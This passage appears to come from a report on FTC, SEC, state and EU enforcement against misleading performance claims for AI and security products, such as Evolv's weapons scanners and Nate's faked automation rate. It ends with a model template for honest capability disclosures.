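The terms of the settlement appear in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). Evolv now needs "competent and reliable evidence" before it makes any of ten kinds of claim about its products:

1. The ability to detect weapons
2. The ability to ignore harmless personal items
3. The ability to do both together
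4. The ability to ignore harmless items that visitors leave in their pockets or bags
5. Detection accuracy, including comparisons with metal detectors
6. False alarm rates, including comparisons with metal detectors
7. Screening speed compared with metal detectors
8. Labour costs, including comparisons with metal detectors
9. Tests and their results
10. Any other material aspect of performance, including the use of AI

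Evolv can't support the third kind of claim by combining a detection rate from a high sensitivity setting with a false alarm rate from a low one.

The order defines competent and reliable evidence as tests, research or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated it objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. There must also be enough of it in light of everything else that is known. Evolv therefore couldn't support a claim with the 25-page version of the stadium report and ignore the results in the 52-page version.

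Under the order, Evolv can still advertise a detection rate if it has the evidence and the claim isn't misleading. EFF misreads the order when it describes it as blocking Evolv from making any statements on these subjects and asks what the company would have left to sell. The order doesn't set a minimum detection rate or make Evolv publish its evidence. A school has some assurance that Evolv must have tests behind its advertising, but it may still have to ask for the results.

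The restrictions on Evolv's claims are permanent, whereas IntelliVision's and Workado's orders last 20 years. Evolv must keep copies of its advertisements and customer complaints for the FTC to inspect. For the first eight years, it must also give a copy of the order to everyone who helps market its products. FTC staff may pose as customers to check what Evolv's salespeople tell them.

### Which schools could cancel

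The order gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts without owing any fees for the period after cancellation. It covered schools and districts that had signed up for Express between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, but excluded three groups:

- Those that had tried Express in a pilot of at least 30 days before buying
- Those that had bought 15 or more scanners
- Those that had added more scanners over 45 days after first using Express

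Neither the order nor the commissioners' statements explain these exclusions. The exclusions probably reflect how much a buyer had to rely on Evolv's advertising. A school that ran a pilot had seen the scanner at work, a repeat buyer had chosen it again after using it, and a large district had the means to investigate before spending so much.

This logic works for false alarms but not for missed weapons, which neither a pilot nor longer use reliably reveals. A 30-day pilot contains about 21 school days, so at the hypothetical school with 20 weapons a year, only two or three would arrive during the pilot. Excluding large buyers is also debatable, because a large district could have paid for proper trials but may not have, and it had more money at stake.

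The exclusions helped keep the remedy small. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), schools could cancel contracts for about 237 (4%) of the 5,323 scanners Evolv had in use. These contracts were worth about $3.9 million a year, and $10.5 million over their remaining terms.

### The commissioners' dispute over the remedy

Two commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could give schools the right to cancel their contracts. The agency had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which since the *AMG* ruling allows injunctions but not refunds. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but dissented from this part of the order. Evolv's school contracts contained no right to cancel, so a school that left early would normally have owed the fees for the full term. Holyoak argued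 that the order rewrote the contracts and effectively gave schools a refund. Section 19(b) expressly lets courts cancel or change contracts, while Section 13(b) doesn't mention either power.

Ferguson considered Holyoak's view sensible but reached the opposite conclusion. The complaint alleged that Evolv was still enforcing contracts it had won by misleading schools, which Ferguson regarded as a continuing violation that an injunction could stop. In common law, undoing a contract means returning both sides to their positions before signing, which includes paying money back. The order only stopped Evolv from collecting future fees, but Ferguson still thought it put the FTC "on the very edge of its authority".

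For example, under a four-year contract at $25,000 a year, a school that cancelled after two years would avoid the remaining $50,000 but recover none of the $50,000 it had already paid. A school that had paid the whole price in advance would save nothing by cancelling.

Holyoak compared the case to a dealer deceiving a car buyer into purchasing an extended warranty, and said that Ferguson's reasoning would let the FTC undo that purchase. This overstates Ferguson's position, since the buyer would escape only future payments. But Holyoak is right that losing $50,000 in future fees costs a seller as much as refunding $50,000. The comparison with Section 19(b) is also a strong argument, because it suggests that Congress mentioned contract changes when it wanted to allow them.

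Evolv had agreed to the terms, so the judge did not need to rule on the dispute. Another company could still contest a similar order and win. The FTC would then have trouble helping customers locked into long contracts, except through the slower process that Section 19(b) requires.

### Evolv's reply

Evolv said that it disagreed with the allegations and had admitted no wrongdoing. Mike Ellenbogen, its interim chief executive, was pleased that the settlement included no monetary relief and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology".

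Evolv was right that it had made no admission and paid no money. In the order, Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations, except for the facts needed to give the court jurisdiction. But the lack of a payment is little indication of how strong the case was, because the FTC couldn't have won refunds under Section 13(b) even if it had proved every allegation.

Evolv's statement about effectiveness is true only in a narrow sense. The FTC didn't allege that Express finds no weapons, and it didn't ask the court to stop Evolv from selling it. But it did challenge the scanners' effectiveness by alleging that they failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings. A parent who read only Evolv's statement could easily conclude that the government had found nothing wrong with how well the scanners worked.

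Ellenbogen also said the inquiry was "about past marketing language". This is legally correct, since a company can sell a mediocre scanner as long as it describes it accurately. However, the marketing described what the scanner could do, so the FTC couldn't call those claims false without also criticising the scanner's performance. Evolv said it would highlight capabilities and limitations in future marketing, and it appointed a director of advertising law and policy.

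### How many schools cancelled

Five of the 65 school customers who could cancel did so, according to Evolv (2025). They had 24 of the 237 scanners and paid about $445,000 a year in total. All five asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. Four of the eligible customers bought a total of ten more scanners after the settlement.

The result is good evidence that most of these schools, which had used the scanners for at least 17 months, preferred keeping them to cancelling. Some districts elsewhere had also done their own tests. Lawrence Fernandez, the safety director at Madera Unified School District, told Cera and Koppelman that law enforcement professionals had walked through the scanners with "every weapon imaginable". He was satisfied with the results but acknowledged that some small knives could get through at lower settings. A spokesperson for Rio Rancho's schools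 in New Mexico said security staff regularly test the scanners' accuracy.

But the 92% retention rate doesn't show that the original claims were accurate. Schools kept their contracts by default, and any that cancelled had to find another way to screen pupils. If the contracts ran for the usual four years, they had only about 16 to 30 months left when the notices went out, which limited the savings from cancelling. The rate also leaves out schools that had already left, such as the Utica district, which cancelled after the stabbing.

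Evolv had to notify schools, in the FTC's wording, that some of its marketing claims were misleading. The notice didn't specify which claims, though it linked to information about the lawsuit. Including the 58% detection rate for knives might have led more schools to test their scanners, even if they then decided to keep them.

### The shareholder suits and the SEC inquiry

Shareholders began suing Evolv in March 2024, alleging that it had misled them about how well its products worked and how it recorded revenue. Unlike the schools, they obtained a monetary settlement, with Evolv agreeing to $15 million, of which its insurers would pay $14.3 million (Evolv, 2026). A judge gave preliminary approval in April 2026 and scheduled a final hearing for 24 September. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) reports that the shareholders estimated the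 payment at about 9% of the most they could have won, which they said was more than twice the median for similar cases in 2025.

The $15 million reflects more than the harm done by the scanner claims. In October 2024, Evolv disclosed that it had recorded revenue too early or incorrectly over about two years, and it later confirmed that some sales had involved terms outside the written contracts. Cera and Koppelman put the accounting error at $4 million to $6 million and the resulting fall in Evolv's market value at $300 million. Much of the shareholders' loss may therefore have had little to do with scanners missing knives or raising false alarms.

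Other shareholders sued Evolv's directors and executives on the company's behalf. Evolv's *Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2026) describes a settlement that would require the board to discuss compliance with the FTC's order at least once a year for five years. Each year, the company's top lawyer would also have to review marketing claims about Express with the staff responsible for them. Evolv's insurers would pay $1.3 million to the shareholders' lawyers. The court had preliminarily approved the settlement by August 2026 and set a final hearing for 21 October.

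The SEC subpoenaed Evolv in February 2024 as part of an inquiry into its marketing, and later requested more information. The inquiry was still open in August 2026 and had already lasted longer than the FTC's entire case. Evolv had set aside $0.1 million for the matter by the end of June 2026 but warned that the eventual cost could be substantially higher. Federal prosecutors in New York separately asked for documents about the accounting errors, but told Evolv in August 2025 that it was no longer under investigation.

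## How the SEC treats AI claims made to investors

Besides its inquiry into Evolv, the SEC has brought cases against several sellers of security products for misleading investors. The SEC did not have to measure how well the products worked in these cases, because it alleged that the sellers had claimed sales, contracts and tests that never happened.

### What the SEC must prove

The SEC relies mainly on two provisions. Rule 10b-5 bans fraud in connection with buying or selling securities, such as company shares. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 bans fraud in offering or selling them. Both apply to start-ups that raise money privately and to companies listed on a stock exchange.

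The SEC usually has to show that someone made a false statement or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. A company generally doesn't have to disclose everything it knows about its product, but if it tells investors that its scanner caught 98% of the weapons in a test, it may also have to tell them that the test used only pistols.

The false or missing fact must also be material. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, given everything else investors know. Investors and customers can differ on what is important. A scanner's poor detection of knives matters to any school that buys the scanner. It may not matter to investors if the seller has 50 other products, but it almost certainly does if the scanner is its only product.

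The provisions differ in the state of mind they require, as the SEC set out in its complaint against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate:

| Provision | What it bans | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Schemes, misleading statements and deceptive practices | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(1) | Schemes to defraud | Intent or recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money through misleading statements | Negligence is enough |
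| Section 17(a)(3) | Practices that deceive buyers | Negligence is enough |

A person is reckless if they ignore an obvious danger of misleading investors, and negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. Investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5, but most courts don't let them sue under Section 17(a). The Justice Department can prosecute wilful violations of either provision.

Suppose a company's engineers report that its AI agent correctly closes 60% of alerts without help, and that analysts agree with 95% of its recommendations. While selling shares, the chief executive tells investors that the agent closes 95% of alerts alone. If the chief executive knew the right figure was 60%, the statement would violate Rule 10b-5. If the chief executive carelessly misread the report, the SEC could still sue under Section 17(a)(2).

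Securities law has no general equivalent of the FTC's requirement that a seller have evidence before making a claim. A company that guesses its detection rate is 99%, and later confirms the figure in a test, has broken the FTC's rule but hasn't told investors anything false. It could still be liable if it implied that the figure came from a test. The SEC has stronger remedies, though. It can ask a court to impose penalties, make defendants give up their profits and bar executives from running public companies, while the FTC often can't obtain money.

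### Where puffery ends: the SolarWinds case

SolarWinds sells network management software. Hackers working for Russia hid malicious code in its updates. According to Federal Times' *SEC sues SolarWinds for alleged cyber neglect ahead of Russian hack* (2023), the attack reached several federal agencies, including the Justice Department, as well as over 100 businesses and research groups. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Tim Brown, alleging they had misled investors about how well the company protected itself. The case didn't concern AI, but it led to an unusually detailed ruling on which security claims count as statements of fact.

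In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but let the agency pursue its fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on the company's website (Pillay, Riely and von Moltke, 2024, *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*). In the statement, SolarWinds had made specific claims about its security, including its passwords and its limits on employees' access. The SEC alleged that the company's own staff knew these claims were wrong.

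Engelmayer dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds had praised its own security. He considered the praise puffery, too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. An auditor can check whether a company requires complex passwords, but not whether it "takes security seriously".

SolarWinds had written the Security Statement for customers, but Engelmayer reasoned that investors could read it too, since it was on a public website. A company that sells detectors therefore can't assume that only the FTC will care about the claims on its product pages.

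The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, on terms that prevent it from suing again over the same claims. It said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. Other judges may follow Engelmayer's ruling but don't have to.

Many security professionals had opposed the lawsuit because the SEC used employees' internal warnings as evidence. They feared that staff would stop writing such warnings, which companies need in order to fix their weaknesses. This is a serious drawback, but internal records are often the only evidence that a security claim was false, since outsiders can rarely test it.

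### What the SEC charged Intrusion with

In 2020, the cybersecurity company Intrusion promoted its product Shield as using AI to "immediately neutralize threats" in network traffic. Intrusion announced that Shield had stopped 461,562 threats at three companies in the first three days of a beta test. In another press release, it reported a median false positive rate of 0.001% of all traffic.

The SEC's charges concerned other statements. According to the SEC (2023), Intrusion falsely claimed that most or nearly all of the companies in the beta test had become paying customers, when fewer than half had. The SEC also said Intrusion misled investors about the background of its chief executive, Jack Blount, and about three customer relationships, in one case by announcing a contract that the customer had never signed.

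The Register reports that 13 companies took part in the beta test and six bought Shield. Five of the 13 allegedly had ties to Intrusion, including its public relations firm and a business whose chief information officer was Blount's son-in-law. Intrusion also advertised early adoption by a Fortune 100 company, although it had no such customer.

Intrusion settled in September 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations. Blount settled on the same basis in April 2024 and accepted a ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. He paid no penalty because he couldn't afford one, according to the SEC (2024).

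None of the charges the SEC announced concerned whether Shield stopped attacks, although Intrusion's performance claims were open to challenge. In its press release, Intrusion compared Shield's 0.001% false alarm rate with a finding by the research organisation Ponemon Institute that mistaken alerts happen 33% of the time at most cybersecurity companies. Intrusion's figure was a share of all traffic, while Ponemon's appears to be a share of alerts. On a network with 10 million events a day, 20 of them malicious, a 0.001% rate would produce about 100 false alarms. Even if Shield caught all 20 attacks, 83% of its alarms would be false, compared with Ponemon's 33%.

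The count of 461,562 threats is also weak evidence. It averages about 51,000 per company per day, which suggests that Shield was counting routine automated probes.

The SEC didn't address the claims about Shield's performance, but that doesn't mean it found them accurate. A few documents can show whether a customer signed a contract, whereas showing that Shield performed worse than advertised would have required technical tests and probably expert witnesses. The false sales figures gave the SEC a simpler case against the same people. The figures may also have misled investors about performance, because investors could reasonably take purchases by nearly all the testers as a sign that Shield worked.

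Rule 10b-5 covers false claims about a product's detection rate as much as false claims about a company's customer list. The Intrusion case therefore shows a limit on what the SEC is likely to pursue, not on what it legally can.

### Tests that never took place

Kubient's claims about its fraud detector, KAI, became part of a fraud case. In late 2019, the company was running short of money and planning to sell shares to the public. It agreed to scan another company's data with KAI for $1.3 million and to buy data from that company for about the same amount. The two companies paid each other without providing the agreed services, according to *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The "two large enterprise clients" mentioned in Kubient's share offering documents were this company and an affiliate.

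Kubient recorded the $1.3 million as revenue, and it made up about 95% of the company's total at the time of its initial public offering in August 2020. The SEC alleges that Kubient's chief executive, Paul Roberts, told one employee to fill the clients' folders with data from other customers, then told another what amounts of fraud to write into the reports. It also alleges that when the finance chief noticed that the amount of data in the reports didn't match the invoices, he and Roberts agreed to change the reports, and the finance chief then sent them to the company's auditor.

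An employee who had helped develop KAI discovered the deception on 22 December 2020, the day a second share offering began, and reported it to the head of the board's audit committee. The test had never taken place, but Roberts then wrote to the clients that its data might not have been theirs and offered a free retest. They declined, saying they had "received a ton of value" from Kubient's team. A buyer who had called these clients for a reference would have heard praise for the test.

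Kubient raised about $33 million in the two offerings. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and in March 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. The company went bankrupt.

In its complaint, the SEC pointed to the revenue to explain why the false statements in the offering documents, including the statement that KAI caught 300% more fraud, were material. It added that the underwriter, the bank that handles a share sale, probably wouldn't have gone ahead if it had known about the revenue. Federal prosecutors separately described Roberts' claims about how well KAI worked as material misrepresentations. Their description supports treating a detector's performance as important to investors in its own right, especially when the detector is the company's main product.

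Nobody had to test Kubient's KAI to show that the 300% figure was false, because KAI had never scanned the clients' data. The SEC would have had a harder case if Kubient had run 12 real tests and published only the best one, because it would have had to show that investors needed to know about the other 11.

C-Hear, a Texas start-up that sold a file format for storing data securely, raised more than $4.2 million from at least 48 investors. The SEC (2026) sued the company and its former chief executive, Adena Harmon, in February 2026. It alleges that they falsely told investors that outside organisations were trying out C-Hear's main software and that the federal government had tried and failed to hack one of its products. It also alleges that Harmon concealed past convictions for financial crimes and took about $641,000 of investors' money for personal use.

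Even if true, the alleged claim that the government tried and failed to hack the product would be limited evidence of its security, much like a perfect score in a small test. Investors would also have needed to know how long the government spent and which methods it used before drawing any conclusion. The SEC doesn't need to examine these questions if it can show that the attempt never took place. No court has ruled on the SEC's allegations.

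### AI cases outside the security industry

The SEC's first AI-washing cases, in March 2024, concerned investment advice. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), Delphia claimed to use machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found that neither had the AI abilities it advertised. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

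Presto Automation's claims were closer to the claims of autonomy that security companies make. Presto sold restaurants an AI system that took drive-through orders. According to the SEC, the company claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, although workers helped with the vast majority of orders. Presto also failed to disclose that its early units ran on another company's technology. It settled in January 2025 under Section 17(a)(2), which doesn't require the SEC to show intent. Presto paid no penalty because of its cooperation and poor finances. DLA Piper's *SEC emphasizes focus on "AI washing" despite perceived enforcement slowdown* (2025) cites this settlement and the Nate case as examples of AI claims that "go beyond puffery and cross into deception".

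Forecasts can also lead to liability. GenesisAI, a start-up that planned a marketplace for AI products, raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, but its marketplace was in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. It also advertised a waitlist of customers that didn't exist. The SEC (2026) alleged negligence, and the company and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, settled in August 2026 without admitting the allegations. Cheishvili agreed to pay about $109,000 in total, or 2% of what investors had put in. That is little compensation for investors, but the case shows that the SEC will sue over careless claims as well as deliberate ones.

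### Nate's 93% to 97% success rate

Saniger's case is the fullest public account of how a founder allegedly faked an automation rate. The app from his company, Nate, was supposed to let customers buy from any online shop with one tap, using AI to fill in the forms. Saniger told investors it could "transact online without human intervention", and he raised more than $42 million between 2020 and 2021.

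Before investing, one fund asked Saniger how often the app failed "today" and a person had to step in. On 28 February 2020, Saniger replied that the success rate was 93% to 97%, and above 99% on the sites Nate's target customers used most. According to the SEC, contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were completing virtually all orders by hand. The fund invested $4 million five weeks after his reply.

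Saniger had said that the figure covered "the automation piece only", left out problems such as declined credit cards, and assumed that Nate's users represented the whole world. His lawyers might argue that he was describing how well the software could work, not the share of orders it was completing. But the fund had asked about human involvement "today", and the SEC alleges that his answer implied that most orders needed none.

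One of the fund's employees had also tried the app by buying something from an online shop, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also allegedly gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their orders quickly. An investor can't detect such an arrangement from a demonstration, because the customer sees a completed order whether software or a person filled in the form. The fund would have needed to see Nate's internal records of how it processed orders.

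In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate secret. The SEC says an employee told him in a message on 11 June 2021 that the rate was "essentially zero". That month, Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

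Prosecutors say Nate acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. In autumn 2021, it began completing a significant share of orders with bots, simpler programs that work only on websites they have been trained to use. These efforts might support an argument that Saniger expected the AI to work soon, but they are a weaker defence of claims that it already worked, particularly if he had received the June message.

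In June 2022, the news site The Information questioned whether Nate really used AI. The company failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

In April 2025, the SEC (2025) sued Saniger, seeking penalties, the return of his profits and a ban on running public companies. Prosecutors charged him the same day with securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry up to 20 years in prison. He pleaded not guilty, and a court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

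The criminal case was still at an early stage in June 2026, when Quinn Emanuel reported that pretrial motions were due in September and a court conference was set for 5 November. The SEC's case had moved more slowly because the agency had to deliver its complaint to Saniger in Spain. Quinn Emanuel describes the matter as the first about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement, so a verdict would give other companies their first real guidance on how courts judge these claims. However, companies would learn little from a conviction based on secret workers and staged demonstrations about how a court would judge a company that ran a real test but described it too favourably.

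### The SEC's priorities since 2025

In February 2025, the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose work includes combating fraud involving AI. In May, Madiha Zuberi, a lawyer in the unit, said "rooting out" AI-washing was an immediate priority. She said the staff were checking whether companies really used machine learning or had put an AI label on ordinary rule-based software. Her examples included trading algorithms, chatbots and AI investment advice, but not security products.

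In a May 2026 speech, David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, called his approach "back to basics", with a focus on fraud in share offerings, accounting and company disclosures. All the security cases above fit that description. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the agency's enforcement chief has said its lawyers are looking for two kinds of AI fraud: the use of AI to deceive people on social media, and companies' failure to properly disclose their own use of AI.

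These statements suggest that the SEC will keep suing companies that claim to have AI they don't have or hide that people do the work they attribute to AI. They offer less reason to expect cases against companies whose detectors use AI but miss more threats than advertised. The SEC's inquiry into Evolv's marketing could lead to such a case, but the agency may close it without filing one.

The SEC has no special disclosure rules for AI. In March 2025 its acting chair, Mark Uyeda, called for a "technology-neutral" approach and warned against being "overly prescriptive". That December, a committee that advises the SEC on behalf of investors recommended guidance requiring public companies to disclose how AI affects them. The SEC doesn't have to follow the recommendation. *The Rising Tide of AI-Washing Cases in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Christie and Manningham, 2026) reports that the committee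 complained of a "lack of consistency" in current disclosures.

### Shareholder suits

Shareholders can sue over a claim whether or not the SEC does. SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder suit over its security, a year before the SEC brought a case it later dropped. Evolv's shareholders won a settlement while the SEC was still investigating.

Securities class actions related to AI are becoming more common. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks securities suits, counted seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. They were still a small share of all securities class actions, which numbered more than 200 in 2024. Kasner, Musoff and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, described a surge in such claims in February 2026.

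Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) divides AI securities suits into three groups. In AI-washing suits, shareholders allege that a company lacked the AI abilities it claimed. In capability suits, they allege that a company's AI product didn't perform as advertised. The rest are ordinary fraud claims against companies involved in AI. A suit over a weapons scanner that missed knives would be a capability suit.

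Shareholders face obstacles that the SEC doesn't. Under Rule 10b-5 they must show that they relied on the false statement, at least indirectly through the share price, and that it caused their loss. They must also set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. This is especially hard with detectors, because the best evidence of a high miss rate is often a test report that only the seller has. Shareholders may need a former employee or a leaked report to start a case.

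Companies usually respond by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. At this stage, the judge assumes the shareholders' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so a claim that survives may still fail later.

Upstart, an online lender that used AI to judge whether borrowers would repay, told investors that its model had a "significant advantage" over FICO scores, the standard American credit ratings, and could respond "very dynamically" to economic changes. A federal court in Ohio let shareholders sue over both statements, partly because they alleged that the model lacked these "verifiable advantages". An analyst can check whether one model predicts missed payments better than another, even though the word "significant" is vague. A court could apply the same reasoning to a security company that advertises a significant advantage over metal detectors.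 This account of the ruling comes from Christie and Manningham, whose law firm represents investors in such suits.

The exact wording of an autonomy claim can matter too. The chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, had said its cars operated with "the human out of the loop". According to Alston & Bird (2025), a federal court in Michigan found that a reasonable investor could take this to mean that the cars needed no human input. The defendants didn't dispute that people helped operate the cars, so the court let the legal claim over this statement proceed. It dismissed claims over statements that the cars were "fully driverless". A car that staff help from a distance is still driverless in one sense, because nobody is at the wheel, but it is harder to say that those staff are out of the loop.

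In September 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder suit against Tesla over its self-driving technology. The judge ruled that some of the statements were forecasts, which the law protects in many shareholder suits, and that the shareholders hadn't adequately alleged fraud over the others. A listed security company therefore takes less risk by predicting that its agent will close 90% of alerts next year than by claiming that it does so now, as long as it warns investors about what could go wrong. The protection for forecasts doesn't apply to initial public offerings or to cases brought by the SEC, so GenesisAI couldn't use it to defend its revenue projections.

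## What an honest capability disclosure would contain

The FTC and the SEC can act against false claims, but neither requires every security company to publish how well its product works. A company can stay within the law by quoting no figures. Buyers can ask for figures in a capability disclosure, whose essentials fit on one page. In this written statement, the seller says what the product does, how well it works and under which conditions, and gives the evidence.

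### What to include and why

A disclosure should start with the product's intended use, since a detection rate measured at a stadium may not hold at a school. It should also list what the product can't detect, such as hidden guns or ceramic knives. A school that knows these limits can decide which other safeguards to keep.

The seller should give the detection rate and the false alarm rate, both measured at the sensitivity setting it will install. If customers can change the setting, they need both rates for each option. A school could then work out, before switching to a more sensitive setting, how many more searches its guards would have to do.

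A single detection rate depends heavily on the mix of weapons the tester chose. Suppose a scanner finds every pistol but only 58% of knives, the share Evolv's scanner found in a 2021 stadium test. Its detection rate would be 79% in a test with equal numbers of pistols and knives, but 96% if only one weapon in ten was a knife. Reporting a separate rate for each type of threat prevents the choice of mix from distorting the results.

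Percentages should come with the counts behind them and a 95% interval, the range of true rates that reasonably fit the result. If a scanner misses 12 weapons in 300 trials, its measured miss rate p is 4%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for percentages, gives the interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 300 trials and 95% confidence (z = 1.96), the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2.3% to 6.9%. A simpler, common textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.8% to 6.2%. It fails when a product makes no mistakes in the test, because it then gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the product perfect.

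Buyers also need to know how many alarms to expect each day. When threats are rare, this is close to the number of people or files scanned per day multiplied by the false alarm rate. A school can therefore estimate its workload without knowing its base rate, though it needs the base rate to estimate precision.

The seller should state which steps people perform, who employs them, and whether the published rates include their work. It should also state who designed the tests, paid for them and edited the report. That information would have revealed the role Evolv allegedly played in its stadium test. The disclosure should list every other test of the same version, because a seller could otherwise run four tests and publish only the best one.

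An honest disclosure would list known failures, even if the seller can't yet say how often they occur. It would also give the software version and test date, because an update can change both error rates.

### A completed disclosure

An imaginary company might fill in the form for its walk-through scanner like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Finding guns and knives on pupils and in their bags, one person at a time |
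| Exclusions | Weapons without metal, explosives, people walking side by side |
| Sensitivity setting | Level 4 of 6, as installed |
| Detection rate | 288 of 300 trials with 60 different weapons (96%) |
| Miss rate | 12 of 300 (4%), 95% interval 2.3% to 6.9% |
| Misses by type | 1 of 100 with handguns, 2 of 100 with long knives, 9 of 100 with short knives |
| False alarm rate | 160 of 2,000 pupils without weapons (8%), 95% interval 6.9% to 9.3% |
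| Expected alarms | About 80 a day for every 1,000 entries |
| Work done by people | The school's guards search everyone the scanner flags |
| Source of the evidence | A laboratory designed and ran the test and wrote the report. The company paid and set up the scanner. |
| Other tests of this version | One, by the company: 3 misses in 50 trials |
| Known failures | Laptops and metal water bottles cause most false alarms |
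| Version and date | Software 3.2, tested in March 2026 |

The separate results for each weapon change how a school should read the 4%. If four in five weapons at the school are short knives and the rest are split evenly between the other types, the expected miss rate is 7.5%. With only 100 trials for each type, the intervals are wide, from 0.2% to 5.4% for handguns and from 4.8% to 16.2% for short knives. A buyer can't tell from these results whether the scanner is better at finding handguns or long knives, but it almost certainly has more trouble with short knives than with either.

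If each search takes two minutes, 80 alarms a day would occupy one guard for two hours and 40 minutes. In the hypothetical school where pupils bring a weapon on 20 of 180,000 entries a year, the scanner would find about 19 weapons and raise 14,400 false alarms, so about one alarm in 750 would be real.

Before filling in the form, the company might have advertised that its "AI detects every weapon while pupils walk straight in" and that independent tests had proved it. An honest version would be:

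"Our scanner found 288 of 300 hidden weapons in a laboratory test we paid for, including 99 of 100 handguns and 91 of 100 short knives. At the same setting, it stopped 8 in every 100 pupils who had no weapon."

This disclosure is still good advertising, because many schools would be glad to find 99 of 100 handguns. It also puts the false alarms next to the detection rate, where readers who skip the footnotes will see them.

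The form needs small changes for other products. For an AI agent that closes security alerts, it should give the share of real attacks that the agent dismisses, how often the agent finishes the task without human help, and the name of the underlying model. For a guardrail, it should report results on attacks copied from a public collection separately from results on attacks by people who had time to adapt to the product.

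### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. The two limits are the same number, so a hospital would have needed to know how "critical" differed from "severe", who had checked the summaries and how many they had read.

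By the rule of three, a company must check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to check. But someone would still have to compare 300,000 of them with the patients' records, and at five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces' advertised error rates and called them "likely inaccurate". The company settled in September 2024 and denied wrongdoing. The state doesn't appear to have published its own estimate of the error rate, so outsiders can't tell how far off the advertised rates were.

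Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes the terms, which last five years. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must clearly explain what the figure means or have an outside auditor substantiate it. It must disclose any financial arrangement with people who endorse its products. It must also give hospitals documents explaining the product's intended purpose, known risks and limitations, and ways of using it that make errors more likely. Kelley Drye suggests that businesses could turn these terms into questions for other AI sellers.

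The settlement covers much of what a good disclosure should contain, but it doesn't require Pieces to publish an error rate. The company can meet the requirements for advertised figures by not advertising any. It can also choose between explaining a figure and having it audited, so an auditor could confirm a figure that hospitals still misunderstand.

### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act requires sellers of "high-risk" AI systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

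*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices that other EU safety laws cover. The stated reason is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system on sale before the duties take effect for its category can stay on sale under the old rules unless its design changes significantly, so some buyers will still get no figures in 2028.

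Many security products fall outside the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the entry on remote biometric identification doesn't cover systems that search for objects such as weapons without using biometric data. Software that looks for guns in a school's camera footage wouldn't count as high-risk under that entry. A walk-through scanner doesn't become high-risk just because it needs outside approval for its radio emissions, since the 2026 regulation excludes approvals unrelated to health or safety.

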